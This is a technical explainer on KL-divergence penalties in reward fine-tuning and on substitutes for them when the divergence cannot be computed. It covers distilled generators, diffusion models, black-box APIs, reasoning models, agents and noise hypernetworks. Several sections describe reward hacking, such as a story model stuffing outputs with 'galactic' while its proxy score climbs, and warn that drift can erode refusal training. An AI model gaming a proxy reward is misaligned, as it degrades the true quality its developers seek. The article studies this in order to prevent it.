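# Keeping a Fine-Tuned Model Close to Its Reference When the Divergence Cannot Be Computed

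## What the divergence penalty does and what computing it requires

When developers fine-tune a generative model on a reward, they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a trusted *reference model*, which is usually the model that training started from. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. Estimating it takes little computation for an ordinary language model, but is often impractical for an image generator compressed into a single step or a system that outsiders can access only through its inputs and outputs. For some agents that use tools, the divergence has no finite value. In these cases developers need a substitute, and the choice depends on what the penalty was for and which numbers it was calculated from.

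### Reward fine-tuning and reward hacking

Reward fine-tuning starts with a model whose outputs are already passable. The model generates several outputs for a prompt, a scoring function scores each one, and a weight update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this score a *proxy reward*, which training maximises in place of the *true reward* that the developers care about but cannot query. In mathematics, the proxy can be a program that checks answers. For open-ended work, it is often a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer.

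*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower. For example, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen language model to write short stories, for 200 steps of 512 outputs each, against a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The reward model's score kept climbing, but the score on an external creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and had fallen to 54.8 by the last step. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The benchmark only estimates quality, but this repetition is clearly a defect even without it.

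Baldo and colleagues' training loss already included a KL regulariser, so including such a term does not by itself prevent reward hacking. Repairing the reward model did not help much either. In a parallel experiment on clinical counselling, they retrained it on about 15,000 new pairs aimed at the exploits they had found, and the policy hacked the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. *GARDO* (2025) describes the same problem in text-to-image training, where image quality fell as the proxy reward, a text-recognition score, rose.

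### Reverse and forward divergence

Write π for the fine-tuned model and π₀ for the reference. For a fixed prompt, the *reverse* KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over outputs of the fine-tuned model. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

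Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers, A, B and C.

| Answer | Reference | Fine-tuned | Log-ratio | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.588 | −0.294 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.40 | 3.689 | 1.476 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 1.19 |

Nearly all of the divergence comes from C, which the reference produces 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model produces 40% of the time. A's contribution is negative, which is possible for a single term even though the total divergence is never negative.

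The *forward* divergence, KL(π₀‖π), averages over outputs of the reference instead. Here it is about 0.48 nats, because the reference rarely produces C and the large change in C's probability therefore gets little weight. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of long reinforcement-learning runs, points out that the reverse direction penalises a model for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but not for abandoning valid ones. A model that always answered A would have a reverse divergence of only log(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, even though it had dropped B, while its forward divergence would be infinite. Reward fine-tuning nearly always uses the reverse direction, so a model can lose much of its variety and still have a low penalty.

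### The penalised objective and its optimum

The usual objective is

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where E[r] is the average proxy reward over the fine-tuned model's outputs and β sets how much reward must justify a given departure. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, implemented it by changing the reward of each output to r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), whose average is the expression above.

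This objective has an exact optimum, and the derivation is short. Define the *tilted distribution*

τ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ) = −β·KL(π‖τ) + β·log Z.

Since β·log Z does not depend on π, and KL(π‖τ) is never negative and is zero only at π = τ, τ is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, which assumes only that Z is finite. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) adds that any other model falls short of the best attainable value by exactly β·KL(π‖τ). The exponential form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Gibbs distribution in statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s.

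The fine-tuned model in the table above is in fact a tilted distribution. Give A a reward of 0, B a reward of 0.69 (log 2) and C a reward of 4.28 (log 72), and set β to 1. The weights become 0.90 × 1, 0.09 × 2 and 0.01 × 72, which sum to 1.8, and dividing by 1.8 gives 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Changing β with the same rewards gives:

| β | A | B | C | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.095 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
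| 2 | 0.809 | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.976 | 4.39 |

As β grows without limit, the optimum returns to the reference and training achieves nothing. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the reference supports (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). At β = 0, the policy is no longer restricted to outputs the reference supports. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that the best policy then repeats the single top-scoring output, and that this would hold even if the reward were perfect. In practice the reward is imperfect, and the results are worse. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty and got continuations such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

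The formula also shows why a small β is dangerous when the proxy is wrong. Suppose C is worthless and its reward of 4.28 is entirely the reward model's error. That error multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(4.28/β), which is 72 at β = 1 and 5,184 at β = 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the general result that the effect of a proxy's error grows exponentially as the penalty weight falls.

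### What the computation needs

The reverse divergence is an average over the fine-tuned model's outputs, so a direct estimate takes three things:

- samples from the fine-tuned model;
- the fine-tuned model's log-probability for each sample;
- the reference model's log-probability for the same sample.

An autoregressive language model, which writes a text token by token, supplies everything needed to estimate the divergence. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. The developer has the fine-tuned model write an answer and saves the log-probability it computes for each token. The developer then runs the same answer through the frozen reference model to get the log-probability it would have given each token. Subtracting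 the reference model's log-probabilities from the fine-tuned model's and summing the differences gives the log-ratio for that answer. The average log-ratio over many answers is the estimate.

The computed penalty remains an estimate because the exact sum would have to cover every possible text. Even the 24-token continuations that Ziegler and colleagues used, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, allow about 10¹¹³ texts. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note that the set is infinite without a length limit, and that the plain sample average is correct on average but noisy and can be negative. In the three-answer example, a batch containing only A would give −0.59 nats. Better estimators exist, and in *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that how developers place an estimator in the training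 loss can determine whether a run stays stable.

The forward divergence is averaged over samples from the reference instead of the fine-tuned model, but computing the log-ratio inside the average still requires both models' probabilities.

Adjusting β during training also requires measuring the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they raised β by up to 2% per update when the measured divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

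### Why the penalty counts as a safeguard

A reward model is fitted to a limited sample of outputs, and most of that sample comes from the reference model or something close to it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a penalty partly for this reason, to keep the policy from producing outputs too unlike those the reward model was trained on. The penalty was also meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. To test the effect of weakening the penalty, they trained summarisers at a range of values of β and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people liked the summaries less while the predicted score kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

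If a developer has trained the reference model to refuse dangerous requests and tested that it does, those results also apply to a fine-tuned model only to the extent that the two models behave alike. Fine-tuning can change behavior outside the setting where the reward was applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a rise in goblin metaphors in the company's models to a reward meant for one optional "Nerdy" personality. During training, the metaphors increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that personality.

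A small divergence limits how much a model's behaviour can change, but the values people use in practice can allow large changes. At 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that how often outputs to a given prompt show a particular behaviour can differ between the two models by at most ten percentage points. At about 9.8 nats, which is less than the target Ziegler and colleagues set for sentiment, a behaviour that the reference shows once in a million outputs can rise to three in four. The penalty does not rule out such a shift, but the optimiser will make it only if the gain in proxy reward outweighs the penalty.

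Staying close to the reference also does not ensure that the model changes in the right direction. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, while training still kept the model writing natural language. Overnight, the model learned to write coherent, sexually explicit text from any opening, however innocent.

Some researchers think the penalty is overrated. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy, and cites large training runs that dropped it with good results. GARDO argues that a constant penalty also keeps the model from good outputs that the reference would never have found. Both criticisms are fair, but the runs the Wasserstein paper cites are reasoning runs. One explicitly uses rule-based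 rewards, where a program checks the answer and the proxy is harder to exploit than a learned preference score. These runs are weak evidence for dropping the penalty when the reward model may be unreliable, or when safety training may be lost, since a mathematics checker does not score safety.

### Intractable and ill-defined

People say that a divergence "cannot be computed" in two different situations. In the first, the divergence is *intractable*, meaning that it has a finite value but nobody can calculate it exactly. For language models, sampling gives a close enough estimate. Diffusion models turn noise into an image over many small steps. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that the probability of each step is available but the probability of the finished image is not, so the log-ratio cannot be calculated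 however many images one draws. Because the divergence still has a true value, one can ask how far any approximation or bound lies from it.

Here, a divergence is *ill-defined* when it has no finite value to approximate. It is either infinite, because the fine-tuned model can produce an output to which the reference gives probability zero, or meaningless, because the two models do not share a set of outputs on which to compare them. Amini and colleagues have to exclude the infinite case by assumption before they build their estimator. If the reference in the three-answer example gave C a probability of 0 instead of 0.01, the divergence would be infinite, yet a batch of samples that happened to miss C would still give a finite estimate. Neither more samples nor a better estimator can fix an ill-defined divergence, so the developer has to change what is being compared.

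## Finding which part of the divergence cannot be computed

When a developer cannot calculate the reverse divergence, four questions locate the problem:

1. Can the developer draw samples from the fine-tuned model?
2. Can the developer get the fine-tuned model's log-probability for each sample?
3. Can the developer get the reference model's log-probability for the same sample?
4. Does the reference give a positive probability to everything the fine-tuned model can produce?

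If only a log-probability is missing, the divergence is intractable. If the answer to the fourth question is no, it is ill-defined.

Which part of the divergence cannot be computed depends on what counts as an output. For an image generator, the output could be the finished image or the whole sequence of sampling steps. For a reasoning model, it could be the answer alone or the reasoning and the answer together. A model may supply probabilities for one but not the other, so the developer has to define the output first.

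An ordinary language model passes all four tests because it gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability. Sampling settings can reduce some of these probabilities to zero. Nucleus sampling, for example, draws only from the most likely tokens, such as those that together make up 90% of the probability. If the developer defines the reference as the model with that cutoff applied, the divergence can be infinite. Comparing the two models before the cutoff avoids this.

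### Step-distilled generators

A *step-distilled generator* reproduces in one or a few steps what a diffusion or flow model does in many. A one-step generator draws a random noise vector z and computes an image y = g(z) in a single pass through a network g, which returns the image but not its probability. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise Hypernetworks* that a KL penalty on such a model requires the output densities of both the fine-tuned and original generators, and that each density involves a Jacobian determinant.

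The determinant comes from the change-of-variables formula. If g is differentiable and invertible, and z and y each consist of d numbers, then

p(y) = p₀(z) / |det J(z)|, with z = g⁻¹(y).

Here p₀ is the density of the noise, and J(z) is the Jacobian, the d × d matrix of partial derivatives of every output number with respect to every noise number. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains that the absolute determinant is the factor by which g multiplies the volume of a small region around z. If g doubles both coordinates of every point in the plane, the factor is 4 and the density falls to a quarter, since the same probability covers four times the area.

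For a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels, d is 786,432, so the Jacobian has about 6 × 10¹¹ entries and fills 2.5 terabytes at four bytes each. The number of operations needed to compute a general determinant grows with the cube of d (*On Neural Differential Equations*, 2022), which comes to roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ for one image. Many generators work on a compressed image instead, for example one of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. A single graphics processor can compute a determinant of that size, but filling in the matrix takes 16,384 backward passes through the network, and training would need this for every sample at every update.

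Normalizing flows are designed to have exact likelihoods, and they restrict the network to make the Jacobian determinant faster to compute. If each layer has a triangular Jacobian, for instance, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows* (2015) uses layers whose Jacobian determinant can be computed in time proportional to d. Distilled image generators do not have this structure. *Likelihood-free inference with nuisance parameters through normalizing flows* (2026) drops the restrictions and computes whole Jacobians by back-propagation, but for problems with relatively few dimensions.

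More computing power would not settle the matter, because the formula also requires inverting the map. The developer knows which z the fine-tuned generator used to make y. To get the reference's density, however, the developer has to find the noise from which the *reference* would have made exactly the same image, and there may be none. There may also be several. When g maps more than one noise vector to y, the density is a sum over all of them:

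p(y) = Σ p₀(z) / |det J(z)|, over every z with g(z) = y.

If g(z) = z² on the real line, the density at any y > 0 includes contributions from both √y and −√y. Nobody has a general way to list the noise vectors that a deep network maps to a given image, so we cannot compute even the fine-tuned generator's own density unless its map is known to be one-to-one.

*Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial exception, a few-step generator with an additional output that predicts the log-density. It produced calibrated likelihoods in a few network evaluations on CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 ImageNet images. To build a penalty on this, a developer would need the additional output in both models and would have to keep it accurate while reward training changed the generator.

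### Outputs that do not overlap

The change-of-variables formula assumes that the outputs have a density, but some generators' outputs do not. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) gives the example of a progressive GAN, an image generator that turns 512 noise numbers into roughly 3 million output numbers. Its possible images form a surface of at most 512 dimensions in a space of roughly 3 million. The Jacobian is not square, and the surface has zero volume, so the outputs have no density in that space.

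Two line segments show what this does to the divergence. Let z be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the reference outputs the point (z, 0) and the fine-tuned model outputs (z, ε). Each fine-tuned output is only ε away from the reference output for the same z. But for every ε above 0, the reference never produces a point at height ε, so the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. At ε = 0 it is zero. A KL penalty is therefore the same for a tiny shift as for a huge one, and it has no usable gradient to pull the model back. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses this example, with the axes swapped, to argue for the transport distance, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, the transport distance is ε.

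The divergence is also likely to become infinite when training changes the weights of a generator with low-dimensional noise. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that a standard feedforward network confines its outputs to surfaces with no more dimensions than its noise. It also proves that if two such surfaces each receive an independent random shift, however small, they will almost surely overlap only where both models assign zero probability, making the KL divergence infinite in both directions. A weight update is not a random shift, so the theorem does not strictly cover fine-tuning. Still, an update is unlikely to leave the surface exactly where it was, so the divergence will probably go from zero to infinity at the first training step. Making every image very slightly brighter would normally produce the same infinite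 penalty as collapsing the model onto a single picture.

Some changes keep the outputs on the same surface, so the divergence can stay finite. Noise hypernetworks do this by leaving the generator frozen and altering only the noise that enters it. If both models use the same frozen decoder, the developer can compare the compressed images that enter it and ignore the surface that the decoder creates. Distilled diffusion models often start from noise with as many dimensions as the compressed image, and the argument from dimension then does not apply. Their divergence may well be finite, but confirming this would require knowing which images each network can produce.

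Adding random noise to both models' outputs before comparing them also makes the divergence finite. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) shows that noising just one of two identical low-dimensional distributions leaves the divergence infinite at every noise level. In the two-segment example, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to both models' outputs gives a divergence of ε²/(2σ²). With ε = 0.01, that is 0.005 nats at σ = 0.1 and 50 nats at σ = 0.001, so the result is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports σ. Some methods for one-step generators instead add up the divergences over the whole range of noise levels, as *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) describes.

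If a classifier can perfectly separate two sets of outputs, the sets may not overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image generator for 1, 10 and 25 passes over its data, froze it, and then trained a new classifier to tell its images from real ones. The classifier reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even when the images looked good. Perfect accuracy does not prove that the divergence is infinite, because a large finite divergence also makes samples easy to tell apart.

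### Diffusion and flow models with many steps

A diffusion model with a random sampler starts from noise x_T and draws each following state from a Gaussian distribution whose centre the network computes. Each step therefore has a known density, but the density of the finished image x₀ is an integral over all the paths that could have ended there:

p(x₀) = ∫ p(x_T) · p(x_{T−1} | x_T) ⋯ p(x₀ | x₁) dx₁ … dx_T.

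Generating an image reveals only one of these paths. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two common replacements for the missing likelihood: the densities of the individual steps and a lower bound on the likelihood of the final image. Comparing the two models step by step gives the path divergence, which is never smaller than the divergence between their distributions of final images.

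Flow models usually have a deterministic sampler, with no randomness after the starting noise. Their steps have no densities, but the final image does have one, given by a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p₀(z) − ∫ div v dt.

Here v is the velocity with which the network moves a point at time t, and div v is its divergence in the vector calculus sense (unrelated to the KL divergence), the rate at which nearby points spread apart. According to Ai and colleagues, an accurate answer typically takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations per image, and computing div v exactly also takes more work as the number of dimensions grows. For a batch of 512 images and two models, this means between 100,000 and a million evaluations per update, before any gradients. That is far too much computation for a training penalty, but a developer could do it once to audit a finished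 model on a few hundred images.

Diffusion language models have the same difficulty with text. They start from a fully masked answer and fill in tokens over several steps, in no fixed order. A model that fills in a 128-token answer one token at a time can do so in 128! orders, or about 4 × 10²¹⁵, and the probability of the final text is a sum over all of them (*IDRF*, 2026). *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that the left-to-right token probabilities of an ordinary language model are ill-defined here or take a lot of compute. It instead uses a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole text. The difference between the two models' bounds may be above or below the true log-ratio, because either bound may be the looser one. The paper cites evidence that the bound is tight in practice, which would keep this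 error small.

### Black-box models

A black-box model computes token probabilities, but outsiders can read only some of them or none. This affects developers whose reference is another company's model and auditors who want to compare two versions of a product.

Providers differ in whether their APIs return token log-probabilities. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, list OpenAI, Cohere and Google among those that return them, and Anthropic's Claude API as one that does not. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to over 500 models, and found that 23% returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens per position. Reasoning models are often more restricted. For example, Microsoft has listed log-probabilities among the features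 its hosted reasoning models do not support.

An interface that returns log-probabilities may still not return the ones needed to compute the divergence. The reverse direction requires the reference's log-probabilities for text that the *fine-tuned* model wrote, but some closed interfaces return them only for tokens they have just generated, as *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes. If the provider lets users continue a partly written answer, a developer can get around this with one request per token, each time sending the answer so far, requesting one more token, and looking up the actual next token in the returned list.

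The reference model's list of top log-probabilities may not contain the token. OpenAI's API returns at most the 20 most likely tokens per position, according to its *Create chat completion* documentation. If the twentieth has a probability of 0.001, we know only that a missing token's probability is at most 0.001. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives that token a probability of 0.4. Its log-ratio is then at least log 400, or about 6 nats, and could be far larger. Truncation hides tokens that are unlikely under the reference but that the fine-tuned model has learned to produce, and these contribute most to the divergence. Chauvin and colleagues fill such gaps with the lowest log-probability in the list, which is reasonable for detecting that a model has changed but would understate the drift in a divergence estimate.

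Repeated sampling can estimate the missing probabilities. Radvand and colleagues tested which model wrote a text and found that, in most settings, 1,000 samples per token position made the test nearly as accurate as it was with exact probabilities. This result is less reassuring for estimating a divergence, because a token with a true probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in 1,000 samples. Its estimated probability would then be zero, which would make a finite divergence look infinite.

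Hosted models can also return different log-probabilities for the same input. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks in August 2025, and the log-probabilities kept varying around their averages. Anyone measuring drift this way should first compare the reference with itself to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. Once a provider retires a reference model, outsiders can no longer score new texts with it. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026.

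### Models with different tokenizers

Amini and colleagues define the divergence between two language models over a common alphabet. Models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, do not have a common alphabet at the token level. Tokenizers can differ because a developer trims a model's vocabulary to save memory or uses a reference model from another family.

Matching tokens by their spelling can give badly wrong answers. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives the example of the text "111+11=12", which Llama 3 splits so that "12" is the last token. Llama 3 will never continue with the token "2", because its tokenizer always encodes "122" as a single token. A model that writes one character at a time can easily put "2" there. A token-by-token comparison would then give an infinite log-ratio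 even if the two models were equally likely to write "122".

The divergence between the *texts* that the models write is still well-defined. For a complete answer, the developer can turn the tokens back into text, split it with the reference's own tokenizer and score it with the reference. This gives the correct probability if the reference always splits a given text in the same way. Phan and colleagues also make this assumption and consider it compatible with how models behave in practice. Rescoring the text does not give the next-token probabilities that a token-by-token penalty uses. For those, Phan and colleagues derive a fast, exact conversion when one vocabulary is a subset of the other in the order the tokenizer built it. Their exact method for the general case needs a lot of computation, so they also provide an approximation.

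### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought c before its answer a. The developer can easily calculate the log-probability of the two together, but the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every chain that could have led to it:

π(a) = Σ π(c) · π(a | c), over all chains c.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ chains of 1,000 tokens. A developer can sample some chains and average π(a | c) over them, but a rare answer needs many samples. If one chain in 10,000 leads to an answer, a sample of 100 chains will miss it 99% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, it is simpler to run both models many times and count how often each gives each answer.

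Measuring the divergence over chains and answers together avoids the sum, but it also counts differences in how the models reach their answers. Suppose both models always give the right answer to a problem. The reference works it out in 90% of cases and guesses in 10%, and the fine-tuned model does the reverse. The divergence between the answers is zero. If each method corresponds to one fixed chain, the joint divergence is 0.9 · log 9 + 0.1 · log(1/9), or about 1.76 nats. In general, the joint divergence equals the divergence between the answers plus the average divergence between the chains behind each answer, so it is always at least as large as the divergence between the answers. It is too strict for a developer who cares only about answers, but a developer who relies on reading the reasoning has good reason to prefer it. An outsider cannot calculate it for a closed model that withholds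 its reasoning.

### Agents

An agent's transcript mixes text that the model wrote with replies from tools, and its probability is the product of separate factors for the model's text and the tools' replies. To score the model's text under the reference, the developer has to give the reference the same input that the fine-tuned model received, and the log may not contain all of it. OpenAI now compacts the context of long agent sessions in the background by default, and offers an automatic review in which a model approves or denies tool requests. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed how its interface preserves earlier reasoning when a developer edits the beginning of a conversation. If the log omits the compacted context or the preserved reasoning, the developer cannot reconstruct the input. Part of the system's behaviour also goes unmeasured if the log omits the reviewer's decisions and their probabilities,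 but better logging would solve both problems.

Logging would not help if the fine-tuned agent can do things that the reference cannot. For example, if only the fine-tuned agent has a tool for sending email, it will produce transcripts that have probability zero under the reference, so the divergence is infinite. The developer can give both models the tool during the comparison, or compare only the actions they share.

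### Settings and substitutes

The four questions apply to a substitute too, because it may also be impossible to compute. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) compares distributions of input noise instead of images, but its learned noise distribution has no computable density, so the method penalises an upper bound on the divergence. Other substitutes need only samples. *DualHeads* (2026), for example, trains a classifier to judge how closely a few-step generator's images match the reference's.

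The table lists the substitutes that suit each setting. It leaves out early stopping and direct tests of safety behaviour, which apply in every setting, and limits on how far the weights move, which apply whenever the developer has the weights.

| Setting | Missing ingredient | Type of problem | Available substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-distilled generator with noise as large as its output | Output densities of both models | Intractable, if finite | Penalty on the input noise of a frozen generator; divergence between noised outputs; trained classifier |
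| Generator with noise smaller than its output | A density for the outputs to have | Ill-defined once the weights change | Penalty on the input noise of a frozen generator; divergence between noised outputs; transport distance |
| Multi-step diffusion or flow model | Density of the finished output | Intractable | Path divergence; likelihood bounds; comparison of samples |
| Diffusion language model | Probability of the finished text | Intractable | Likelihood bounds; comparison of samples |
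| Black-box model | Some or all log-probabilities | Intractable for outsiders | Estimates from repeated sampling; comparison of samples; selection among the reference's own outputs |
| Models with different tokenizers | A shared set of tokens | Ill-defined for tokens, well-defined for text | Scoring the re-split text; converted token probabilities |
| Reasoning model, answers only | The sum over chains of thought | Intractable | Joint divergence over chains and answers; comparison of sampled answers |
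| Agent with an incomplete log | Parts of the context; decisions by other components | Intractable from the log | Divergence over the logged model output; comparison of behaviour |
| Agent with tools the reference lacks | Positive reference probability for the new actions | Ill-defined | Same tools for both models; comparison of shared actions |

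## Constraining the input noise of a frozen generator

A one-step generator turns a random noise vector into an image, so a developer can change its images by changing either its weights or the noise. After a change to the weights, nobody can compute the KL divergence between the old and new image distributions, and it may well be infinite. Changes to the noise are easier to measure because the original noise follows a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density has a simple formula. The developer can compare the new noise with that distribution without knowing the probability of any image.

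### From noise to images

Let p₀ be the original noise distribution, q the new one and g the frozen generator. By the *data-processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory,

KL(images made from q ‖ images made from p₀) ≤ KL(q‖p₀).

Passing two distributions through the same function can make them harder to tell apart but never easier.

In the three-answer example, suppose the reference is a function of one random number z, uniform between 0 and 1. It answers A when z is below 0.90, B when z is between 0.90 and 0.99, and C when z is above 0.99. To imitate the fine-tuned model, the new noise must fall in these intervals with probabilities 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. If it is uniform within each interval, its divergence from the original noise is 1.19 nats, the same as the divergence between the answers. If the noise that produces A instead falls uniformly in the lower half of A's interval,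 the answers keep the same probabilities and their divergence is still 1.19 nats, but the noise divergence rises by 0.5 · log 2, to 1.54 nats.

As with a reasoning model's chains and answers, the noise divergence equals the output divergence plus the average divergence between the two noise distributions conditioned on each output. This extra term is never negative, so the output divergence cannot exceed the noise divergence. The proof doesn't require g to be invertible or the images to have a density, so it also covers generators whose images lie on a low-dimensional surface.

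The drawback is that training can only change how often the generator produces each of its outputs. If no noise vector makes the generator draw a legible sentence, changing the noise distribution won't make it draw one.

### Noise hypernetworks

Eyring and colleagues train a network f, the *noise hypernetwork*, that reads a noise vector z and the prompt and returns a correction. The generator then receives z + f(z) instead of z. A training step goes as follows:

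1. Draw a prompt and a noise vector z.
2. Compute the correction f(z).
3. Generate the image y = g(z + f(z)).
4. Compute the loss ½‖f(z)‖² − r(y), where r is the reward.
5. Send the gradient of the loss back through the frozen generator and update f.

The hypernetwork reuses the generator's frozen weights and adds small trainable low-rank matrices. Its last layer starts at zero, so at the start of training the noise is unchanged and the model is the same as the reference.

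The distribution that training aims for is a tilted distribution over noise:

q*(z) = p₀(z) · exp(r(g(z))/β) / Z.

Images generated from noise drawn from q* follow exactly the tilted distribution τ, the optimum of KL-penalised training. For any set of images S, the probability that noise from q* produces an image in S is the average of exp(r(g(z))/β)/Z over the original noise, where vectors whose image falls outside S contribute zero. When z is original noise, g(z) is a sample from the reference, so this average is also the probability of S under τ.

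The inequality is also an equality at this optimum, because the log-ratio of q* to p₀, r(g(z))/β − log Z, depends on z only through the image. In principle, a developer therefore loses nothing by penalising the noise divergence instead of the image divergence, provided that f is flexible enough to produce q*.

### The exact noise divergence and its approximation

The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the corrected noise. If the map from z to z + f(z) is invertible and J is the Jacobian of f, the density at z + f(z) is p₀(z)/|det(I + J)|. The log-ratio to the original density at the same point is

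log p₀(z) − log p₀(z + f(z)) − log|det(I + J)| = z·f(z) + ½‖f(z)‖² − log|det(I + J)|.

For Gaussian noise, Stein's lemma makes the average of z·f(z) equal to the average of Tr J, the sum of the diagonal entries of J. Hence

KL(q‖p₀) = E[ ½‖f(z)‖² + Tr J − log|det(I + J)| ].

Computing a large determinant for every sample would bring back the computational burden that made the image divergence impractical, so the training loss keeps only ½‖f(z)‖².

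How much this leaves out depends on how quickly the correction varies. Suppose that the corrections for two noise vectors never differ by more than L times the distance between the vectors, with L below 1. Eyring and colleagues expand the logarithm as a power series and show that the omitted terms are then at most

d · (−log(1 − L) − L),

where d is the number of noise values. With d = 32,768, the size of a compressed image with 32 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, the limit is about 176 nats for L = 0.1 and 1.6 nats for L = 0.01. For comparison, the targets that Ziegler and colleagues set for whole text continuations were 6 and 10 nats.

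Simple corrections can reach this limit. If f(z) = −0.1z, so that every noise vector shrinks by 10%, the squared penalty is 164 nats but the true divergence is 339. The squared penalty can also overestimate the divergence. Rotating the noise by 10 degrees within pairs of coordinates leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, so the divergence is zero, but the squared penalty is about 498 nats. The squared penalty is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the divergence, and the data-processing inequality guarantees nothing about a model when only the squared penalty is known.

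Shrinking is the more worrying case, because noise that varies less produces images that vary less. In one dimension, the correction f(z) = −az multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by 1 − a:

| a | Remaining standard deviation | Squared penalty | True divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.318 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 1.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.490 | 4.11 |
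| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | infinite |

Removing all variation along one direction adds half a nat to the squared penalty, when it should add an infinite amount. Removing it along all 32,768 directions would add 16,384 nats, so the penalty prevents the generator from collapsing onto a single image. It does much less to prevent a collapse along a few directions, which would matter if those directions controlled something like composition or the age of the people shown.

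The loss also limits how large the corrections can be. A correction of zero has no penalty, so any hypernetwork that improves on it must raise the weighted reward by more than the penalty it adds. If the weighted reward rises by 3, the root-mean-square length of the corrections is below √6, or about 2.4, while the noise vectors are about 181 long. But a short correction can still vary quickly from one noise vector to the next, and L depends on that variation. Eyring and colleagues do not enforce L < 1 during training, relying instead on the penalty and on starting the corrections at zero.

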